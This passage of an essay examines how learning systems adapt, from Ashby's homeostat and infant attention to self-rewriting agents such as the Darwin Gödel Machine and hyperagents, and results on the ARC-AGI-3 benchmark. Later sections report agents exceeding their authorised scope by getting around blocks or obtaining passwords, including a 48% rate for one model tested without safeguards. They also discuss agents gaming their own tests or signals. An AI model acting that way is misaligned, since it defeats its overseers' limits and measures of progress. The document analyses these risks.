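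Another solution is a motor that holds the vent shut. The true $b$ is then always 0.1, so one estimate is enough, and the controller needs 1.5 units of heat every hour instead of an average of 2. The motor also makes new outcomes possible. If the greenhouse has warmed to 24 °C, turning the heater off with the vent shut cools it only to 22.4 °C in an hour. With the vent open and 0.4 units of heat, it ends the hour at exactly 20 °C.

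### Three grades of change

Systems that change themselves in this way differ in how much they can change:

1. Selecting: the system changes which of its existing inputs or actions it uses. The controller starts reading a vent sensor that was already wired in.
2. Adding: the system gains an input or an action that it did not have. The controller writes a program that fetches the wind forecast.
3. Changing the learning procedure: the system revises how it learns. The controller replaces the halfway rule with one that looks for alternation.

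This section also covers changes to the learning procedure, because systems that adapt their interface often change how they learn too, and because the old procedure may not be able to use a new input. These changes don't quite fit the definition of interface adaptation, since a controller can make them without observing or controlling anything new.

The line between selecting and adding depends on where one draws the interface. A language model with access to a command line can already run any program the computer will accept, so when it writes a new tool, it is only combining actions it already had. But if the interface is the list of tools the harness offers, it seems fair to call this adding, because a new tool can make practical something that would otherwise have taken fifty separate commands.

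### Ashby's homeostat

In March 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who later worked with Conant on the good regulator theorem, completed the homeostat, one of the first machines that could reorganise itself. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The position of each magnet determined the current its unit sent to the other three, and those currents pushed the other magnets. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either settled in the centre or swung further and further out.

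The machine worked in four steps:

1. The magnets move under the present settings.
2. If they settle near the centre, the settings stay as they are.
3. If a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch moves to its next position and replaces some of the settings with new ones, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers.
4. The magnets move under the new settings, and the process repeats until they settle.

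Each of the four switches had 25 positions, so there were 390,625 combinations.

Ashby called such a system ultrastable. An ordinary stable system returns to balance after a push, while an ultrastable one also finds new settings when the old ones no longer work. In one test of the homeostat, he reversed a connection so that the magnet moved away from its balance point, and the first new setting brought it back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat found settings that kept it stable, but they depended on the fibre, so it became unstable when he took the fibre away.

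Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's autopilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot backwards, it makes a slight roll worse and keeps doing so to the end. An ultrastable autopilot would do the same only until the tilt triggered its switches.

He saw a similar process in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When the biologist Herbert Jennings released a cloud of red particles over one, it bent to the side, then briefly reversed the water current that brings it food, then contracted into its tube. When the particles kept coming, it broke loose and swam away to build a tube elsewhere. *Stentor* already had all of these responses, but swimming away also changed what it would encounter next.

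The homeostat selects among settings that Ashby built in, and its 45-degree limit is a very simple form of self-monitoring. It doesn't record which settings worked before, so it searches at random for each new problem. This would take far too long in a large machine. If twenty parts each have an even chance of getting a suitable setting, and all twenty must be right at once, random switching needs about a million tries on average.

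### Choosing what to look at

A system can also choose its inputs for the information they are likely to provide, which researchers call active perception. Dupoux and colleagues quote the psychologist James Gibson, who wrote in 1966, "We see in order to move and we move in order to see". In the 1980s the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy treated active perception as a control problem, in which a robot's interpretation of the data so far determines where it points its camera next. For example, a robot that cannot tell from one picture whether a mug has a handle can move and look from the other side. This is close to dual control, except that the action may change only the robot's view and not the mug.

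Babies too young to walk around an object can still decide when to stop looking at it. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, studied this in 42 infants aged about seven or eight months. Each infant watched a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly, and the chance of a toy appearing inside varied between boxes, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. Each animation ended when the infant looked away for a full second, or after one minute.

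Kidd and colleagues measured the complexity of each event as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that an ideal observer would have given it after counting the earlier events. If the toy has appeared $n$ times in $N$ openings, their model gives

$$p(\text{toy}) = \frac{n+1}{N+2}$$

After four appearances in four openings, a fifth appearance has a probability of 5/6 and a complexity of 0.26 bits, while an empty box has a probability of 1/6 and a complexity of 2.6 bits.

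The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely when its probability was roughly 0.42 (about 1.25 bits). The effect was small and barely statistically significant. It was much larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes at once, and it remained when the model also considered which object had appeared just before. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites later studies in which children and adults also favoured medium complexity.

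Kidd and colleagues did not measure how much the infants learned, so their results do not show that infants choose whatever they can learn most from. Something can also be moderately complex without being learnable. For example, a toy that appears at random half the time provides one bit of information at every opening, close to the value infants preferred, even after there is nothing left to learn about it. An agent that rewarded itself for learning progress would stop watching the toy at that point.

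### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues want machines to make these choices for themselves. Their proposed design has three parts.

System A learns from observation by building a statistical or predictive model of its sensory input. For example, between six and nine months, infants become better at telling human faces apart and worse at telling monkey faces apart. Language models also learn this way when they train on text. System A can use enormous amounts of data, but it cannot decide what data it needs next and has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences.

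System B learns from action, by trial and error, as children do when they learn to walk. It can discover solutions that nobody has shown it, but it usually needs a huge number of attempts and a clear reward.

System A can give System B a world model to plan with, a simpler description of its surroundings, and a reward for exploring whatever System A can't yet predict. System B can in turn move the sensors to where System A has most to learn, or provide useful data while pursuing some other goal. Programs such as MuZero already combine the two systems, but engineers decide in advance how to combine them.

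System M, for meta-control, would take over that job. It never handles images or motor commands directly. It receives a few summary signals about the state of the system, and it opens and closes the connections between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. Dupoux and colleagues write it as a policy, $\pi(a^m \mid s^m)$, whose inputs $s^m$ include:

- signals about the system's own thinking, such as prediction error, confidence, novelty and how much it is learning;
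- events that evolution has made important for the species, such as a face, a direct gaze or an approaching object;
- signals from the body, such as pain, tiredness or low energy.

The outputs $a^m$ connect or disconnect data streams, switch Systems A and B between learning and merely operating, give them targets or internal rewards, and replay memories. They serve three functions, and AI researchers have already built separate pieces of each:

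| Function | In animals | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting inputs | Infants prefer faces and voices | Programs that replay the experiences they predicted worst |
| Adjusting goals and rewards | Some abilities are easiest to learn at a certain age | Training tasks that get harder as the agent improves |
| Switching modes | In sleep, the brain shuts out the senses and replays memories | Agents that choose between a quick reaction and a long search |

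In the greenhouse, System M might detect that the prediction error stays high despite learning, and connect the vent sensor to the world model. That would be selecting, in the sense used above. The design is much less specific about how a system could acquire a sensor that nobody had installed.

Building all this is difficult because each part depends on the others. System A needs data from System B's actions, System B needs System A's model, and System M needs sensible signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues suggest copying evolution, with one optimisation inside another. A set of numbers $\phi$, which works like a genome, determines how a system starts its life:

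$$A_0,\, B_0,\, M = \text{Init}(\phi)$$

In the inner loop, which corresponds to a lifetime, Systems A and B learn from the environment under the direction of M:

$$A_{i+1},\, B_{i+1} = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{Env})$$

In the outer loop, which corresponds to evolution, the designers search for the $\phi$ that gives the best results over a whole life:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_0,\dots,A_K,\ B_0,\dots,B_K)$$

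People would write only the measure of success $\mathcal{L}$ and the environments. This would take an enormous amount of computation, because each simulated life provides only one data point for the outer loop, which may need millions. Dupoux and colleagues propose starting with simple environments and gradually making them less predictable.

They have not built the system. They call the design "a blueprint, a conceptual sketch" and think fully autonomous learning with a broad scope is probably decades away. As evidence for the design, they say that animals do something similar and that fragments of it already work.

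### Should meta-control stay fixed?

M has no index in these equations because it stays the same for the system's whole life. Dupoux and colleagues describe it as a hardwired table that determines when to explore, plan and act. They acknowledge that this may seem extreme, since people pick up new ways of learning from their culture, for example at school.

They reply that a fixed M can still support advanced kinds of learning. To learn from a teacher, a system needs an M that reacts to signals such as pointing or a direct gaze and passes on whatever the teacher indicates. To learn from imagination, the system can have M feed Systems A and B memories instead of sensations and disconnect the muscles, then train on the imagined attempts that succeed.

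This reply is good but incomplete. A computer's processor is also fixed, yet it can run any number of programs. If the greenhouse controller had a permanent rule to start reading another sensor when the average error has not fallen for a day, it could find the vent sensor without help. That would meet the definition of interface adaptation, because the controller would have changed what it observes.

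But a system with a fixed M cannot correct M. Suppose the greenhouse thermometer starts reading three degrees too high. The controller revises $b$ until the thermometer shows 20 °C at the end of every hour, but the plants are at 17 °C. The measured error is small, so the permanent rule never applies. A rule that compared two thermometers would catch the fault, but only the outer loop could produce that rule, in some later generation. So the system adapts in the full sense only together with the process that designs it, much as Kenton and colleagues counted the thermostat as an agent only in combination with its designers.

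It is also hard to test whether M is fixed in people, because a fixed M and a changed M can produce the same behaviour. When a student discovers that testing herself works better than rereading, her M may have changed, or Systems A and B may have learned a new skill that the same M switches on.

Adding a second controller to improve M would only move the fixed part up a level. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes this point about self-improving systems in general, and its solution is to let the part that makes the changes edit itself.

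### Agents that change their own tools, training and code

A harness is ordinary software, so a language model that can program can also rewrite the harness it runs in. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, a 2025 software-repair system that revises its own tools while it works. If an agent like this keeps losing its place in long files, it might write a small program that shows only the relevant lines and use it from then on, with no change to the model's weights.

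In SEAL, also from 2025, a model writes training examples from new material, and a training program uses them to update the model's weights. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write examples that lead to better results on a later test. The model therefore has some control over how it learns, and the results of its choices shape its later ones. Its designers still provide the material, the test and the training algorithm.

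The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) lets an agent edit its own code. It starts with a single programming agent and repeats a cycle:

1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Study its failures and write an instruction about what to improve.
3. Have the agent edit its own code accordingly.
4. Test the new version on programming tasks and add it to the archive if it works.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions because a mediocre version sometimes has excellent descendants. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, but it tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

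*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14% to 38% on the tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, so some of the improvement was specific to the tasks it had practised on. SICA, another agent from 2025, improved from 17% to 53% on a different sample of SWE-bench problems. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that SICA edits its entire codebase.

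Programming is an unusually favourable case because getting better at programming, unlike getting better at poetry, also makes an agent better at editing itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change the procedure that writes the instructions in step 2. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made that procedure part of the code the agent can edit. They tested several versions on two other jobs: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The scores are medians from five runs on new tasks. For the paper predictions, a score of 1 would mean perfect accuracy.

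| Version | Papers | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand for these jobs | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagent whose editing procedure stays fixed | 0 | 0.21 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 exaggerates the improvement. The starting agent scored 0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and tossing a coin would score 0.5. The advantage over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The comparison with the fixed editing procedure is better evidence, since it suggests that the agents had become better at improving themselves.

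Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by moving the evolved agents to a new job, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They froze the editing procedure and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The median improvement was 0 with the original procedure and 0.63 with the evolved ones. Moving only the evolved editing procedure gave 0.62, which is good evidence that the procedure's improvements were general. In longer runs, where the procedure could keep changing, this advantage mostly disappeared. After 200 attempts, the transferred agents scored 0.64 and agents that started from nothing scored 0.61.

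Some hyperagents also developed self-monitoring. One wrote a program that recorded each generation's score and subtracted an earlier group's average from the latest group's. Another stored note recorded that a recent change had "over-corrected", with accuracy on the papers down from 61% to 52% and the agent accepting 94% of them. The next version tightened the criteria. This self-monitoring is very close to what the greenhouse learner lacked, which was a way to check whether its revisions were helping.

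The Mendel Gödel Machine has some of the highest scores among the 2026 successors. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, noticed that earlier systems usually based each edit on a single failed attempt. Their system can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on four parts of the code, any of which could contain the fault. An edit to one chosen at random has a 25% chance of being in the right place. If another failed task shares only one of those parts, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in the shared part.

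With a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the evolved code raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same code scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its usefulness was not limited to Qwen. On 60 SWE-bench problems it reached 78.3%. An earlier successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, had reached 56.7%, but with another model, so the difference doesn't show which method is better.

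Liu and colleagues devised the Mendel Gödel Machine's ways of comparing attempts, and agents cannot redesign them. The system's advantage over earlier methods therefore came largely from people improving the learning procedure, which Zhang and colleagues want agents to do.

| System | What it could change | What its designers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-Agent | Its tools and other parts of its harness, during a task | The model and the task |
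| SEAL | Its training examples and, through them, its weights | The material, the test and the training algorithm |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code, including its tools | The model, the instruction-writing procedure, the tests and the choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the procedure for editing it | The model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
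| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its own code | The model, the kinds of comparison, the tests and the choice of parents |

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses frozen models, so all of its improvement is in the code around them. In all five systems, people decided what counted as an improvement.

### Adaptability and human control

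A system that can change more of itself is harder to control. Dupoux and colleagues expect that the more freedom a system has to explore, the harder it will be to guarantee that it still pursues the goals people intended. They suggest auditing such systems and ensuring that people can intervene in System M or restrict it.

Keeping M fixed helps with this, which is a better argument for doing so than the comparison with evolution. Engineers could study a fixed table before release and know that it would be the same a year later. But an audit of M would show only when the system learns and from which sources, not what Systems A and B will have learned by then.

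They also warn that a system could pursue its internal signals at the expense of its purpose, as animals do when they become addicted. Interface adaptation could make this worse. Suppose the greenhouse controller can choose which thermometer to read and keeps whichever one gives the smallest errors. It might settle on a broken thermometer that always shows 20 °C, and it would then record no errors while the plants froze. A controller limited to one working thermometer could not make this mistake.

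The obvious remedy is to put the test where the system can't change it. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues didn't let the agents change the scoring or the choice of parents. They say this makes the experiments safer and more stable but limits how far the agents can modify themselves. They also kept the final test tasks hidden, logged every change, and had people supervise the experiments. The agents' code ran in isolated containers with limited time and memory and no general access to outside networks.

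These precautions seem sensible for research on benchmarks, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that they are enough. Hiding the final test does not stop an agent from finding ways to score well on the training tasks without becoming more useful. Logs help only if somebody can read them in time, and a system that rewrites itself could eventually change faster than people can check. Zhang and colleagues have already tried letting agents improve the choice of parents, and their directions for future work nevertheless include letting agents revise their own evaluation. Revising the evaluation would be like letting the greenhouse controller decide what temperature the plants need.

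## Which current systems meet which criteria

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher without any change to its weights. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The original harness, the software that ran the model on the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as much output.

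### What counts as the system

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol became a better learner depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the weights alone, it did not change. If it includes the harness, it learned much more from each game under the new settings. The system could also include the laboratory. OpenAI's staff read through the model's attempts, noticed that it had to figure out the game anew on every move, and changed the settings. The model and the laboratory together thus monitored the model's learning and changed how much of its own past it could see, but the staff did both the monitoring and the changing.

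In the table below, the system is everything that keeps running when no person intervenes. For a language model, that means the weights and the harness. For a system that rewrites itself, it also includes the archive of earlier versions and the program that tests new ones, but not the people who chose the tests. Counting the laboratory as part of the system would make the criteria too easy to meet. Even a thermostat would pass all four if its engineers counted as part of it, since they can predict, learn, run tests and fit a better sensor. Counting only the weights would make the criteria too hard to meet, because a file of numbers does nothing until other software runs it.

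### Eight systems and four capacities

Each column needs its own test:

- **Acting on predictions:** change the goal, or what an action does, and see whether the system chooses differently because it predicts a different outcome.
- **Learning from interaction:** let the system act, restart it with everything it normally keeps, and compare it with a copy that never acted.
- **Self-monitoring:** look for a measurement, made by the system, of whether its predictions or its learning still work.
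- **Interface adaptation:** list what the system can observe and do before and after a run in which nobody intervenes.

The designs of the thermostat and the two controllers are enough to show which criteria they meet. The answers in the other rows come from experiments, though few of these were exactly the tests above. Systems of the same kind differ a great deal, so "yes" in the last four rows means that at least one system of that kind has met the criterion.

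| System | Acting on predictions | Learning from interaction | Self-monitoring | Interface adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: it follows a fixed rule | No: it keeps nothing from past outcomes | No | No |
| Model predictive controller | Yes: it searches its forecasts before every action | No: its model stays fixed | No | No |
| Self-tuning regulator | Yes: it calculates each action from its model | Yes: outcomes change its stored values | No: it doesn't check whether the changes help | No |
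| Frozen reinforcement-learning policy | Partly: it may contain a world model without planning with it | No: training has ended | No | No: designers chose its sensors and actions |
| Language model in a single chat | Yes: GPT-6 Astra planned moves in unfamiliar games | Partly: corrections last as long as the context | Partly: its confidence is somewhat informative | No |
| Language-model agent with tools and memory | Yes: same evidence | Yes: saved notes change later behaviour | Partly: GPT-6 Astra checked its predictions | Yes: Live-SWE-Agent revises its own tools |
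| Self-rewriting research system | Partly: it diagnoses faults but relies on trial and error | Yes: it keeps edits that test well | Yes: it compares new versions with old ones | Yes: it edits its own tools |
| Rat or infant | Yes: rats passed the devaluation test | Yes: rats learned to press a lever for food | Partly: infants' looking times are suggestive | Yes: infants choose what to watch |

The model predictive controller gets a "no" for learning because it retains nothing from its search after it acts, even though it looks more sophisticated than the self-tuning regulator. Engineers often combine the two designs, and the combination would get a "yes" in both columns. Dupoux and colleagues compare fixed controllers to spinal reflexes and planners to animals working out a detour, so a single rat has mechanisms that belong in several rows.

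### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The best evidence for the two language-model rows comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark designed by François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each environment is a game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing moves between turns. The games contain no instructions, words or familiar symbols, so the player has to discover how the game works and what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, and the designers checked that random play doesn't solve them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished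 every level the first time they played.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needed:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI system took, and $h$, the baseline, is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the fifth scores 67%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the system solved 60% of the games.

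Each level's baseline excludes people who failed that level, so it is better than an average person's performance. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The formula counts only moves as actions, so it measures how much experience a system needed, regardless of how much computation it used to think.

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models it listed, at 0.50%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported far higher scores for that newer model on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

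| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, much as OpenAI did in July. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

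Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had also made this comparison. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

### Learning within a game

These results are strong evidence that a language model can learn from the outcomes of its own actions during a game, because nobody told Astra the rules and it could discover them only by acting.

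Comparing the two harnesses strengthens the case. Astra had the same weights in both, but it scored higher at every level of reasoning effort when it remembered more of the game. TNW notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Adapter harness beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. If Astra had relied only on reactions learned in training, its memory of the game should have mattered much less.

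Some of the lower score on the Standard harness may instead come from unfamiliar conditions, because OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and this harness discards it. But the discarded reasoning contained what the model had worked out about the game, so losing it would also make learning harder.

Astra's notes show some of what it learned. In one game it recorded the lengths of several moving parts and then a plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another it recorded the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. ARC Prize describes the notes as compact symbolic world models. The notes are the main reason for the "yes" under acting on predictions, since it is hard to plan several moves in an unfamiliar game without predicting what the first move will do.

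Written plans don't prove that the model used them, though. An experimenter could test this by changing one note between moves, such as the length of a part, and checking whether the next move changed to match. Without that test, we can't rule out that Astra chose its moves without using the notes.

Preparation before the test could also explain some of the improvement. The foundation believes that leading models had learned a great deal about the earlier ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. Those puzzles use numbers to represent colours. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the benchmark. Anthropic had not explained the gains that its Claude Opus 5 later made on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible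 reason for them.

To make preparation harder, the foundation designed the private games to share few mechanics with the public ones. A model trained on thousands of similar games would still have to discover the rules of each new one. Under Chollet's definition, that training would count as prior knowledge and lower the model's intelligence score, but the model would still be learning during the game.

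The chat row is marked "partly" because the learning lasts for a limited time. On the Standard harness, the model has no tools from ARC Prize and replies to each new picture of the board, so playing is much like a long chat. Its notes last until the end of the game.

### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 did not test lasting learning, and its design would make such learning hard to detect because the designers wanted every game to be new. They checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. An agent that remembered every previous game should therefore gain little from its memories.

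The rules also stay the same within each game, so anything a system correctly learns about them stays true. ARC Prize acknowledges that the environments are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. A good score therefore doesn't show that a system would notice if something it had learned stopped being true, as in the greenhouse with the faulty timer.

Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, has published a result on learning that carries over from one game to another. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small model, scored 37.33 without notes and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6's earlier play. With the notes, it also used 65,000 output tokens per game instead of 195,000.

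This is the company's own test, and the notes may have helped simply by listing winning moves. Such a list would produce a high score on the same game without teaching the model how the game works. The ARC Prize Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A better test would use a new level with the same rules and a different layout, where a list of moves would fail but a correct description of the rules would help.

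The notes came from another model's play, so Agno's result counts as learning from interaction only if the two models form one system. The result is still good evidence that notes can preserve what a model has learned even after the context is gone, so the agent with tools and memory gets a "yes".

Memory doesn't guarantee learning. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a version of the agent harness OpenClaw with memory and tools for running code scored only 5.2% on the public games. DreamTeam, in which six agents build a world model as a program and revise it during play, scored 38.1%. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify these scores, and differences between the underlying models could explain much of the gap.

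Commercial products keep what they learn in different places. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI retains the model's reasoning as part of the conversation and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. A correction can therefore last through a long task without changing the weights. Cursor Tab keeps training on users' responses, which changes its weights. If that process runs without people, Cursor Tab gets a full "yes" for learning, even though its model is probably much less capable than Astra. If engineers have to approve each update, part of the learning happens in the company rather than in the system.

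### Monitoring and new tools

A language model in a single chat is rated "partly" for self-monitoring because its confidence gives some indication of whether it is right. Its confidence is a much weaker indication of whether it is still learning.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run its own code. In one game, tu93, which is like a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat, and then one for guards that move. It also wrote `sync_state.py`, which compared Astra's predictions with what it observed.

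That program lets Astra monitor its own predictions, and Astra created it without an engineer designing it for the game. But it doesn't necessarily monitor learning. A mismatch would show that the model of the game was wrong, but not whether Astra's last few revisions had improved it. To check that, Astra would have to keep an earlier version of its solver and run both on the same moves. The agent row therefore gets only a "partly".

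Astra's maze solver is not interface adaptation, because it calculates moves from a board that Astra could already see, and Astra carries them out with the same keys. The solver changes how Astra uses its observations and actions, but not which ones it has. It does help Astra reach outcomes it might otherwise have missed, but so does every other improvement in skill, so if that were enough, interface adaptation would be the same thing as learning.

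Live-SWE-Agent comes closer to meeting this criterion, because the tools it writes for itself can change what the model receives as input. The adaptation is modest, since people had already given the agent access to the files. A greenhouse agent that found an unused vent sensor on the network and started reading it would be a clearer case.

Agents in 2026 have also acted beyond the scope their designers set. This can count as interface adaptation, because the definition doesn't require permission. An agent changes its interface if it gets around a block or obtains a password, because it gives itself new observations or actions. Using a connection that is open but forbidden doesn't change the interface, because the agent could already use it.

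OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a difficult or impossible task and seeing whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra behaved better, but this doesn't show that it lacks the ability to go beyond the target. A system that looks for new options when its existing ones can't succeed is doing what the greenhouse controller needs to do about its vent. A "yes" in the last column can therefore be useful or dangerous, depending on what the system is allowed to change.

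### Systems that rewrite themselves

Self-rewriting systems get "yes" in three columns, but only "partly" for acting on predictions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's instruction for each edit implies a prediction that the edit will help, but the system keeps only the versions that work when it tests them. A system that made random edits could use the same procedure, as evolution does, though it would need many more attempts. To find out how much the predictions matter, researchers could ask the system to estimate each edit's effect before testing it, then compare the estimates with the results.

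These systems are strongest at monitoring. They keep earlier versions, so they can compare an agent that has learned with one that hasn't, which the greenhouse learner never did. Some hyperagents also wrote their own programs to track whether recent generations were improving. But the comparison depends on the test, so if edits make an agent better at the practice tasks and worse at everything else, the system will still record success.

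People play a smaller part in improving these systems than they did in improving GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's staff found and fixed the fault themselves. The hyperagents controlled much of how they learned, because they found faults in their own code and could change how they edited it. People still chose the tasks and the tests that determined what counted as learning.

### Rats and infants

The rats that stopped pressing a lever for a food they had come to dislike passed a good test of acting on predictions. But rats don't always act on predictions, because the same pressing can become a habit after enough rewards.

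Infants are better evidence for learning by trial and error. According to Dupoux and colleagues, children roll, crawl and take a few wobbly steps before they walk steadily, rather than starting by imitating how other people walk. Even children with hearing loss start to experiment with sounds, so early babbling can't simply be copying.

Dupoux and colleagues describe a toddler who might learn about a new toy by exploring it at random, imitating another child, following a parent's instructions or pausing to imagine what the toy could do. Choosing among these methods may involve self-monitoring, because a sensible choice would depend on how well the current method is working, but the child could also switch out of boredom or because someone else has started to play.

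Looking times also don't show whether the infants who watched the animated boxes were tracking their own learning. The clearest evidence that people can judge their own learning comes from students, who can report how confident they are. For rats and infants, "partly" seems the right rating until an experiment can distinguish a judgement about learning from simple boredom or surprise.

Interface adaptation is easier to observe, since the infants chose what to watch and when to stop. This is the least demanding kind of adaptation, because they were selecting among inputs they already had.

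### Do deployed models learn nothing?

In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues wrote that deployed models "learn essentially *nothing*". At the time, the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games without anyone rebuilding it for each one, so the claim is now wrong if it covers everything a model does after release.

Dupoux and colleagues are still largely right about weights. Astra finishes a game with the same weights it started with, so it can keep what it learned only in notes or summaries. Cursor Tab is an exception, but Dupoux and colleagues could reply that people designed its training process and chose what it learns from.

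More broadly, they complain that AI companies have "outsourced" learning to human experts, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores support them on this point. GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same Standard harness because OpenAI trained a new model. A child can get better at a game by playing it every day, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not have gained those points by playing more games, because its weights are frozen and its notes last for only one game.

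### Does current AI have agency but not intelligence?

In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez and his co-authors say that reinforcement-learning agents and language models are not intelligent but give both a "yes" for learning, while Dupoux and colleagues say that deployed models learn almost nothing. The verdicts differ because Hafez and his co-authors count learning during training, even though they froze the reinforcement-learning policies for their tests. For language models, they count training to predict the next token, mostly in text that people wrote. Neither system learned from its own actions after release, so on that evidence neither would get a "yes" in the table above.

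On self-monitoring, they write that "no current AI computes its own decision effectiveness from its own interaction stream". The hyperagents that tracked their own scores are a counterexample, unless "effectiveness" means only bi-predictability. Astra's `sync_state.py` is a partial counterexample because it measured whether predictions were right, but not whether decisions were good.

Hafez et al. argue that language models cannot adapt because designers and users fix the vocabulary, the size of the context window and the settings that control how the model picks words. This is true of a model in a single chat. The argument is much less convincing for an agent that writes its own tools, because the paper defines adaptation as expanding *or reorganizing* what a system can observe, do and bring about. An agent that replaces a long series of commands with one new tool has reorganized its actions,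 even if people granted it access to the computer.

The claim therefore fits the kinds of system that Hafez and his co-authors tested, which were frozen policies and language models in conversation. It is too broad for current AI in general, because some self-rewriting systems meet all three of the paper's extra requirements to some degree.

A stronger claim would be that no current system has reliably used the capacities together. A greenhouse experiment could test this. The agent would start with a single estimate of heat loss and a vent sensor that it could read but had never used. Once its predictions were accurate, the experimenters would switch on the faulty timer without telling the agent. To pass, the agent would have to notice that its corrections were no longer helping, find the sensor and start keeping two estimates. The experimenters would then clear its context and restart it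 the next morning to see whether it still read the sensor.
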